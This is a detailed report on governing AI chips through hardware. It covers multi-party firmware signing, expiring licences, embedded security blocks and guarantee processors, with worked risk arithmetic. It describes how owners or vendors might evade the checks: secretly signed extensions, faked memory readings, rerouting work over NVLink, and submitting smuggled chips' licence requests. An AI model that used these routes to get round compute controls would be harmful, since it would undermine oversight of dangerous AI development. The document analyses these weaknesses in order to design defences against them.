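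Either shortcut would weaken a licensing scheme. If approvers hand their keys to one organisation, it can sign alone for that day. Licensors who issue nine months of licences in advance cannot stop those chips for nine months. Problems much smaller than a pandemic can also delay a ceremony. The Register (2020) reports that an earlier one had to wait while a locksmith spent two working days drilling out a lock.

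### Rules that expire

In their 2025 report on international security, Aarne and Petrie set out a three-part firmware signing scheme for states that do not trust one another. The firmware in their design contains the rules that a chip enforces, so an update can also change those rules.

1. Every approver must sign each update. The approvers would be a small number of major states or blocs, and the factory would install their public keys when it assembles the device.
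2. Each update contains its own expiry date, for example three months ahead. The chip tracks the date with an onboard clock and locks if its owner has not installed a newer version by then.
3. A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

If every signature is required, no state can face a rule it has not accepted. But the approver least worried about AI then sets the limit for everyone, and agreement takes longer with each approver added. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one collective seat.

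Firmware versions would expire because owners may prefer the old rules. Aarne and Petrie considered instead letting owners report which version they run and threatening those who fall behind, but a state could delay updating until everyone else had, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so that fixes spread quickly, and that later ones could last longer once the firmware is stable.

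The expiry date also gives each approver leverage over the others. If they cannot agree on the next update, every chip locks when the current one expires, so any approver can threaten to withhold its signature unless it gets what it wants. The threat is worst from an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its chips would keep running while its rivals' stopped.

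Extensions weaken this threat, but the number of signatures they need involves a trade-off. If any *e* of *n* approvers can extend the current version, it takes *n* − *e* + 1 refusals to block an extension. Requiring one more signature therefore makes extensions harder to abuse, but it also makes hostage-taking easier because blocking an extension takes one fewer refusal.

| Signatures needed to extend, with three approvers | Approvers who can extend old rules by themselves | Approvers who can let every chip lock |
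|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one | All three together |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 | All three together | Any one |

A majority is the balanced choice, though with only three approvers it lets any two gang up on the third.

An extension keeps chips running but does not fix security flaws. If one approver vetoes a security patch, the others can either extend the flawed version or let every chip lock. The approver that vetoed the patch may be the one exploiting the flaw. Aarne and Petrie's scheme therefore handles a deadlock over new rules much better than a deadlock over a repair.

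### Secret extensions

Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules and sign the update, but a few of them then quietly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in some of their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies and point out the weakness of each.

The simplest option is to require more signatures for an extension, but this is subject to the trade-off above. Another is to combine attestation with rollback protection, so that an owner cannot report the new version and then go back to the old one. A state could still move some chips to a secret site and claim that they had gone missing in transit.

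The third remedy is to make conflicting signatures impossible. Each approver would keep its private key inside a tamper-resistant device that numbers or dates everything it signs and will not sign two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research, but some arithmetic shows when the idea could work. It stops a secret extension only if at least one approver would have to sign both documents. With *m* signatures for an update and *e* for an extension, the two groups must overlap whenever

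*m* + *e* > *n*

Aarne and Petrie's scheme always satisfies this condition, since everyone signs the update. A scheme that requires three of five approvers for an update and two of five for an extension does not, because three approvers could adopt new rules while the other two extended the old ones, with no one signing both.

Such a device could not have an ordinary backup, because the copy could sign something the original had refused to sign. Approvers would be better protected against double-dealing, but losing a key would be a more serious problem.

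### Unanimity or a supermajority

The main alternative is to pass updates with a supermajority. States could hold different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think even a few large companies might negotiate a vote. They write that a state needs at least *n* − *k* votes to block an update alone, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number an update needs. The correct minimum is *n* − *k* + 1, as with refusals to sign a licence, because a state with only *n* − *k* votes would leave the others with the *k* votes they need.

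With five votes and a threshold of four, *n* − *k* is 1, but one refusal leaves four votes and the update passes. Under unanimity the mistaken formula gives zero, which would mean that a state with no votes could veto an update. The error does not affect their wider argument, but it would matter in negotiations. If updates needed 10 of 15 votes, a state might accept five votes thinking they gave it a veto, when the other ten could still pass an update.

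Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one a coalition could pass rules that target them. For example, it could slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. The argument against a veto is that a supermajority could otherwise restrain a state that is gaining too much power. Governments might accept that if none knew which of them would be restrained. Aarne and Petrie also consider the case for a veto, which is that AI development with global consequences should need everyone's consent. A veto would be easier to accept if it stopped only research chips, while chips that run existing AI models continued under simpler rules.

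The case for a supermajority is much stronger for security repairs than for new rules, because a veto on a repair leaves everyone exposed, while a veto on a new rule protects the state that casts it from the others. However, a chip cannot determine whether a firmware image is meant as a repair or a rule change. It can only check which parts of the firmware the image alters.

If lock-out were less severe, the choice of voting rule would matter less. O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip whose licence runs out could keep working at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. Hospitals and banks could then keep essential services going, and threatening to withhold signatures would give a party less leverage. But 100,000 chips running at a tenth of normal speed can still do as much arithmetic as 10,000 unrestricted ones.

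A more careful version is a fallback set of rules that takes over when a licence expires. The rules might allow any computation on a small cluster with slow connections, as well as the use of AI models that the authorities have already judged safe. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early designs. Petrie and Aarne add that if the fallback is permanent, nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

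### Forcing an update on an offline chip

An owner can ignore an update that the approvers only publish. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to force owners to update, in which each licence names the lowest firmware version that may use it. If a chip is running version 20 and the approvers have signed version 21 to fix a flaw, a licence that names version 21 will not work on that chip until the owner updates it.

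1. The licensors name version 21 as the minimum in every new licence.
2. The chip uses up its current licence and reads the next one.
3. It compares the minimum, 21, with its own version, 20, and stops computing.
4. The owner installs version 21, which carries the approvers' signatures.
5. The chip restarts, finds that its version is high enough, and accepts the licence.

None of this needs a network, because the owner can bring both files to the chip on a memory stick. If staff would find that tedious, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. It could bring licences into a sealed data centre without letting information out.

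The method works only as fast as licences run out. A chip with a three-month licence can run unpatched for three months, or longer if its owner has stockpiled licences. Ten unused licences of the size in Petrie's example, 10<sup>15</sup> cycles each, would let a chip run continuously for roughly two to four months without the update. Licences measured in cycles last longer if the owner leaves the chip idle, so Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports. Shorter licences speed up patching, but they give the licensors more work and leave less time before licences run out if the licensors cannot meet.

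If licensors name version 21 before the approvers have signed it, chips will stop with no update to install. Poor coordination alone could cause this when different groups issue licences and approve firmware.

Unlike the rollback counter, the minimum firmware version in a licence is reversible. If version 21 turns out to crash some machines, licensors can set the minimum back to version 20 in the next licences, provided that nobody has yet raised the counter. Leaving the counter alone for the first few weeks of an urgent patch would be prudent, since such a patch will have had little testing. The exception is a patch that repairs the licence check itself, because owners who want to evade the check would use those weeks to reinstall the old version.

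### Letting the vendor patch alone

An obvious answer to delay is an emergency route, in which the chip accepts a patch signed only by the vendor. The formula for the effective threshold shows the cost. With a 3-of-5 rule for licences, a 3-of-5 rule for routine firmware and an emergency route that needs one signature,

*t* = min(3, 3, 1) = 1

A chip cannot verify that an emergency is real, so a thief, or a government with an order for the vendor, would label the false image as urgent. The yearly risk in the earlier worked example then goes back to about 2%, the same as with no approvers.

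A time limit on emergency images seems to help. The chip could run one for seven days and then reject it unless the approvers had also signed it. But a vendor could sign a fresh image every week, so the chip would also have to limit the number of emergency images, perhaps to two a year. Even one week may be enough to get around the licence controls, because an image with full control of the chip could overwrite the licensors' public keys or reset the meter. Both limits would have to be in code that the emergency image cannot change.

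The emergency route is safe only if the patch cannot touch the licence check or anything the check depends on, including the meter, the clock, the stored keys and the code that counts approvals. The hardware has to enforce that boundary, because the vendor could falsely label a patch as changing only the network code. The vendor could then repair most of the firmware alone and without delay.

This division fits each side's interests. Customers want flaws that expose their data fixed immediately, and the vendor could fix those without asking anyone. An owner would rather keep a flaw that lets them skip the licence check. The approvers would have to sign the repair for that flaw, but they have the most reason to act quickly.

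A chip without the boundary could use a less ambitious emergency route, which requires fewer firmware approvers than usual but no fewer than the number of licensors needed to sign a licence. If licences need three of five licensors and the same five approve firmware, routine updates could need four signatures and a two-week wait, while urgent ones could need three signatures and no wait. The effective threshold stays at three, since three licensors can sign licences anyway. By the figures above, an urgent patch would be approved within a day 99% of the time.

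### When an approver loses a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research locked itself out of the result of its own election. It had split the power to decrypt the votes among three trustees and required all three, so that no two could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key, and the association had to void the election, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts. According to heise online's *Key gone*, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The rerun required only two of the three trustees to decrypt the votes, and gave them a written procedure for looking after their keys.

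The association could hold another vote, but there is no such remedy for chips that require every approver's signature, because the rule is already built into them. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, a majority could keep extending the last version, but nobody could ever repair it.

The approvers could avoid this by letting four of the five replace a lost key. But those four could then also replace the key of an approver who had lost nothing and merely disagreed with them, which would override that approver's veto. A unanimous scheme therefore needs a way for each approver to recover from losing a key without the others' help.

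Spare keys provide a way to recover when a signing key leaks or goes missing. *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, describes how this works on devices without a network. The manufacturer stores several public keys in protected memory before sale. If a private key is compromised or lost, the start-up code marks the matching public key as revoked in a separate table, and the device accepts signatures made with the next key. Only the start-up code can write to that table. For a licensing scheme, each approver could have its own set of spares and store them in different places.

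If each approver has one spare key, and the two keys go missing independently, the chance of losing both in a year is 0.02², or 0.04%. This cuts the yearly chance that a 5-of-5 scheme loses the ability to sign from 9.6% to about 0.2%. Spares also give thieves more keys to steal. If the chip accepted either key at any time, the theft risk under a 3-of-5 rule would rise from 0.008% to nearly 0.06%, while its risk from lost keys was already very small. Spares are therefore close to essential for 5-of-5 but less useful for 3-of-5, unless the chip ignores each spare until its approver has revoked the previous key.

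The device can use only the spare keys that the manufacturer installed, but storage doesn't have to limit their number much. If the chip stores hashes of the keys, as Caliptra does, three keys for each of five approvers take only 720 bytes.

### Replacing keys without stranding chips

A stolen signing key must be revoked faster than a lost one, but an owner who hopes to use a forged firmware image will not install the revocation on an offline chip. Licensors can force the update by requiring, in new licences, a minimum firmware version that contains the revocation, but this works only once the old licences expire. Shared signing makes the wait tolerable, because one approver's key is not enough to make chips accept a forged image.

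Approvers would also want to replace keys routinely, but replacements can be delayed, as happened with the internet's master key. ICANN meant to replace it every three years. ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) says the first change, planned for 2017, happened a year late because many network operators were not ready. The pandemic and a move to new hardware security modules delayed the second until eight years after the first. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* adds that a replacement key made in 2023 was never used because the modules that held it had reached the end of their support.

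ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it alone on 11 October 2026, giving operators 21 months to adopt it. Before the switch, more than 95% of the systems that reported their status had adopted the key. ICANN warned that users of systems without it would lose internet access. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the switch went ahead as planned and that there were reports of some systems being affected. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

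Similarly, if 5% of a data centre's 100,000 licensed chips missed a change of approvers' keys, 5,000 would reject every later update and stop working once licences required a newer version. Their owner could recover them with an intermediate update that is signed with the old keys and introduces the new ones. Approvers should keep that update available for as long as any chip might need it, including chips that spend two years in a warehouse.

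## Putting the licence check beyond the reach of vendor firmware

Shared signing leaves the licence check in replaceable code, so approvers have to review every release for as long as the chips are in use. A chip designer could instead build the check into the circuits, where firmware can't alter it. An intermediate option is to move the check to a second processor whose firmware needs the approvers' signatures, while the vendor still signs all other firmware.

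### An off-switch in thousands of places

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block contains a random number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, a counter, and a small piece of logic that the chip cannot work without. Each block follows the same steps independently.

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its allowance to zero and holds back its piece of essential logic.
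2. It generates a random 128-bit number.
3. A small processor on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the licensors.
4. The licensors sign each number, which turns it into a licence for one block.
5. The block checks that the licence matches its number and tests the signature against public keys built into its wiring.
6. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
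7. It subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits. At zero it stops its piece of logic until a new licence arrives.

The essential logic can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Other blocks might do part of the chip's addition. If any block stops, it spoils the whole calculation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

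An old licence would work again only if a block happened to repeat a number. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any earlier licence at about 10<sup>−25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. That is enough to license every block on a million chips, with 10,000 blocks each, twice a day for five years.

Most of each block is the signature circuit, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

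10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005,

or 0.5% of the chip. The real cost also depends on the layout, and Petrie concedes that thousands of extra circuits could complicate it.

The licensors' workload is larger. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, each licensor that signs would have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, to give every block two licences a day. Only an automated system could keep up, so licensors would in effect approve customers and let their own computers sign the licences.

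Petrie reports no prototype of this design, and nobody appears to have published one since. The closest recent work is Forzani's Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), which describes a module that disables or slows a system's GPUs when an outside monitor sends it an authenticated message. That could suit a company that wants to stop its own AI system, but not a licensing scheme, because the chips' owner could block the message. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues argue that an off-switch for somebody else's chips has to work through licences that expire.

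### What a firmware signer could still do

Petrie's main concern was physical attack, and his threat tables do not include a rogue firmware signer, but his design still removes most of that signer's power. A false firmware image cannot replace the licensors' keys, lower the number of signatures required or reset a block's allowance, because firmware cannot write to any of them. If three of five licensors must sign, the effective threshold stays at three even when the vendor signs firmware on its own.

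The vendor could still lock chips, because firmware carries the random numbers out and the licences back. A firmware image that failed to deliver them would stop the chip within a licence period. Petrie treats this delivery code as untrusted because it can block a licence but cannot create one.

Firmware also assigns work to the chip's circuits. If some pathways had no security block, a false firmware image could route calculations through them. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks control every pathway. An auditor would need the vendor's full chip design, which is more to ask for than the source code of a licence check.

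Licensors also cannot tell which chip a licence is for, because in the main design the random number does not identify the chip. A company with approval for 1,000 chips could therefore submit a smuggled chip's random number as if it came from one of its own. Licensors could limit the company to 1,000 chips' worth of licences, so that it would have to idle one of its own chips for each smuggled one. But they would not know which chips were running unless the chips could prove their identity, and today that proof depends on the vendor's certificates.

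Petrie describes a variant that would close this gap, though he offers it as a precaution against faulty random number generators. Each block combines a permanent ID with a count of the licences it has used. It records the count by setting one antifuse per licence, a link that the chip can make but cannot undo. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block. A licence for one ID would not work on any other block.

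### Circuits and keys that nobody can change

If the check is hard-wired so that vendors cannot remove it, nobody can repair it either. NVIDIA made this objection in 2025. The forum user erek, in *NVIDIA Reassures Customers*, quotes the company as calling a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Petrie accepts that a faulty block could stop legitimate work, but expects the kind of testing vendors already do on other chip components to reduce the risk.

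Thousands of identical blocks do not protect against a design error, because they would all have the same error. Petrie therefore suggests putting several designs on each chip. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, others a secret key stored on the chip, and others a long list of secret digits that the licensors would reveal a few at a time, which requires no cryptography. Different designs would control different functions, so an attacker would have to defeat them all.

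Requiring a chip to pass several independently designed licence checks makes them harder to bypass, but also makes it more likely that a flaw will stop chips with valid licences. Suppose that each design has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets owners run without a licence, and a separate 1% chance of a flaw that stops chips with valid licences. With four independent designs, the chance that all four let owners through is 0.01<sup>4</sup>, or one in 100 million. The chance that at least one stops chips with valid licences is 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or about 3.9%. A vendor could add a fuse that switches off a faulty design, but whoever controlled the fuses could then switch off the licence check, so the formula for the effective threshold would have to include them.

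The designs that use secrets are also hard to combine with an *m*-of-*n* rule, because anyone who holds a block's secret can answer its request alone, and anyone who holds the only copy can refuse. The signature-checking blocks would still need three licensors, so a sole holder of the secrets could not unlock a chip alone but could stop it by refusing. Giving each licensor a separate secret would avoid this, although the factory that programmed the secrets might see them all.

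Permanent keys carry a risk that grows with the age of the chip. In the earlier worked example, where each of five keys has a 2% chance of compromise a year, an attacker had about a 0.008% chance of getting three of them in one year. If nobody can replace a stolen key, thefts add up. After five years each key has a 9.6% chance of having been stolen, and the chance of losing at least three is

10 × 0.096³ × 0.904² + 5 × 0.096⁴ × 0.904 + 0.096⁵ ≈ 0.0076,

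or about 0.76%. With fresh keys every year the five-year total would be about 0.04%. The same figures apply to lost keys if owners lose them at the same rate, except that the result is then a chip that nobody can license. Petrie recommends backups in several places against loss, and different keys for different batches of chips so that a theft affects only one batch.

A threshold signature would reduce the problem considerably. The licensors could renew their key shares every year, or give a share to a government that joined the scheme later, without changing the public key in the blocks. Old shares would remain a risk, as they would among firmware approvers.

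### A second processor with its own signers

A guarantee processor keeps the licence check in firmware but outside the vendor's control. The vendor still signs the accelerator's firmware alone and can patch it the same day. The guarantee processor's firmware is signed by three of five approvers, who can repair the check or replace a licensor's key after the chips are sold. Because the two processors are separate hardware, the vendor can safely issue an emergency patch alone, provided that the guarantee processor actually controls the accelerator.

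If the guarantee processor only sends a stop signal for the accelerator's firmware to obey, the vendor could sign an image that ignores the signal, and the effective threshold would be 1 again. Petrie and Aarne prefer what they call an interlock, in which the guarantee processor sits on the path that carries data and instructions into the accelerator and can block that path. The accelerator then receives no data or instructions, whatever its own firmware does. Designers can also add an interlock without knowing much about how the accelerator works inside, which suits a vendor that keeps its designs secret.

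Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which connects each server's accelerators to the rest of the data centre, the most promising place for outsiders to modify. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and Amazon fits its own cards in servers that use NVIDIA's GPUs. They estimate that assessing existing cards would take two to four person-years, and that designing an open guarantee processor for card makers to build in would take 10 to 40. The wider programme, including tamper-evident casings and software to check what the chips compute, would cost $10 million to $100 million. They also warn that the big cloud companies have their own network hardware and might find it costly to replace.

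NVIDIA's GPUs already contain 10 to 40 small processors for tasks such as managing the chip, and one group of them has access to the whole GPU. Running the licence check on these processors would avoid the need for new hardware. But NVIDIA keeps the chip's design secret, which would make it harder for auditors to confirm what the code does. NVIDIA also signs the processors' firmware, so the effective threshold would stay at 1 unless approvers had to sign that code too.

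### Working around the network card

A network card can control only the traffic that passes through it. In NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a separate and much faster connection. Another network links the rack to storage and the internet. If the cards cut off a rack whose licence had run out, its GPUs could load data over that other network and keep working together over NVLink, without any false firmware.

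A check in the network card could therefore stop a training run that spans thousands of GPUs, but not one that fits in a rack. The check might be enough for an agreement on the largest training runs. It would be a weak control on the use of finished models, many of which run comfortably on a 72-GPU rack.

An interlock closer to the accelerator closes these routes but is harder to build. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory and 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, compared with 128 gigabytes a second over its connection to the wider network. A guarantee processor on the faster paths must handle that traffic without slowing the chip, and designers would have to revise it for each new chip generation.

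The accelerator's firmware could also send the guarantee processor false information. It has little opportunity to do so when a licence only turns a chip on or off, since the guarantee processor can measure time with its own clock. Rules about what the chip computes are more vulnerable because the guarantee processor has to read the accelerator's memory to check them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might fake those readings, which pass through several other components on the way. When they wrote, NVIDIA's data-protection mode also blocked outside devices from taking such readings.

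To catch false reports from the firmware, Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor redo a random sample of the accelerator's work. They aim for a processor about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU, so it could recheck roughly one operation in 192. If the firmware reported 1,000 false results, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − (191/192)<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 99.5%. Rechecking catches a false result only if it does not follow from the inputs the guarantee processor sees. Firmware could therefore pass by showing it a complete and genuine calculation for a harmless task while using the rest of the chip for something else. Cross-checks against power use and timing might expose this, but they leave open how difficult the deception would be.

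### Rules that no later update can change

If the guarantee processor can be updated, enough approvers acting together can still change any rule. Chip owners may fear this more than they fear the vendor, and the 2025 reports discuss permanently removing some decisions from the approvers' control.

David Dalrymple, who devised the original version of the guarantee processor scheme, wanted its initial rules to limit all later ones, so that no update could, for example, force chips to report back to an authority. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think this is probably infeasible in early versions. It would need a bottom layer of firmware that is correct from the start and that nobody can update, and a formal language that defines terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" exactly. The people with power to set the rules might also not agree to limit themselves. Aarne and Petrie add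 that a principle such as not disadvantaging particular states is very hard to turn into a technical test.

A narrower limit would make the fallback rules for expired licences permanent, so that no later update could take away the small clusters and approved models they allow. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights. States might then accept updates by a 3-of-5 vote without insisting on a veto, because a state that lost the vote could return to the fallback rules. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this if the fallback rules shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

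Each part of the baseline has a weakness. Approving a model forever is risky because people may discover its dangers long after its release. If any single state could add approvals, it could use them to get around the common rules. A limit on cluster size assumes that small clusters stay harmless, but better algorithms steadily increase what a small cluster can do. The chip would also have to verify that its cluster is small and has only a slow connection to the outside. A flaw in that test would be as permanent as the baseline and would let owners join small clusters into a large one. No one has to agree to computing that the baseline allows, so the effective threshold for it is zero.

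Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which rules may only become more permissive. The simplest version needs no special hardware, because the approvers publish optional updates and owners install only those that give them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie imagine it being used after a serious AI incident, when governments might first ban all computing above some moderate scale and then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Its drawbacks are that approvers could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger, add new kinds of control, or compel owners to patch a flaw that let them escape existing controls.

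A ratchet of this kind protects owners but not licensors, because removing the licence check makes the rules more permissive, and the ratchet would accept a false image that did so. To protect licensors, the chip would need a fixed rule that no update may remove the need for a licence, and that rule would be most secure in the circuits. The embedded off-switch amounts to such a rule.

### Trust in the designer and the factory

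All of these designs still require trust in whoever designs and makes the hardware. The vendor's engineers lay out the security blocks and a chip factory makes them, so a deliberate flaw added at either stage could defeat the check. An owner with good enough equipment could also defeat it by altering finished chips. Hard-wiring does limit when the vendor can weaken the check. If the check depends on firmware, a thief with the signing key or a government with a court order can unlock chips sold years ago, whereas the design of a hard-wired circuit has to be weakened before production, and the altered chips remain as evidence.

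Aarne and Petrie suggest further protections during manufacturing. The factory could lock its equipment to make only the approved design unless an international representative authorises a change. It could also send chips from each production line to randomly chosen test sites, then assign finished chips to buyers at random so that nobody could arrange to receive an altered batch.

Rival blocs that trust neither each other's factories nor a joint one could each supply a guarantee processor for every device. The device would lock unless the two processors agreed, so a chip could be unlocked without a licence only if both blocs cheated, though either bloc could lock it alone. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following the majority, so that any two could unlock a chip or lock it. Both arrangements still need a shared casing to protect the circuit that compares the processors'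 answers. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings, one from each bloc. They put the extra cost of duplicate parts at perhaps five percent of a device's price.

### Threshold, repair and time

The table assumes that licences need three of five licensors, that the guarantee processor's firmware needs three of five approvers, and that the hardware is sound when it leaves the factory.

| Where the licence check is | Effective threshold | Who can repair it after sale | Time to wide use |
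|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware that the vendor signs alone | 1 | The vendor | About a year, on existing chips |
| Firmware that the vendor and three licensors sign | 3 | The vendor and three licensors | A new generation of chips, or sooner with a joint key |
| Guarantee processor in the network card | 3 for work across many racks, 0 within one rack | Three approvers | 2 to 4 years if it fits easily |
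| Guarantee processor on every path into the accelerator | 3 | Three approvers | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Security blocks in the circuits | 3 | Nobody | Probably 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The one-year figure comes from Petrie's 2024 firmware design. Petrie and Aarne reached the longest range by adding two estimates. Vendors might need one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerators, and figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, suggest that older chips then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years. Petrie gives no figure for the security blocks, but they need the same kind of redesign.

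The count starts when the manufacturer begins serious work, so a vendor that began in December 2026 would reach this point between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The estimate also assumes that the stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it did up to 2025. Slower growth would keep old chips useful for longer. Vendors also have little experience with this. Sharma writes in *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column from November 2026, that companies usually disable chips remotely through software, firmware or licensing.

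A firmware check needs no new chips, so it could arrive first and cover the chips in use now, but its effective threshold would be 1 unless the vendor shares its signing power. A guarantee processor on the data path seems the better long-term choice for rules that will need revising, because the approvers can repair it. Security blocks are better suited to the rule least likely to change, which is that a chip needs a licence to run. A chip could have both, with the blocks enforcing that rule and the guarantee processor handling everything else. For several years after either one appeared, data centres would run old and new chips side by side, and smugglers would buy the old ones because they lack the new hardware.
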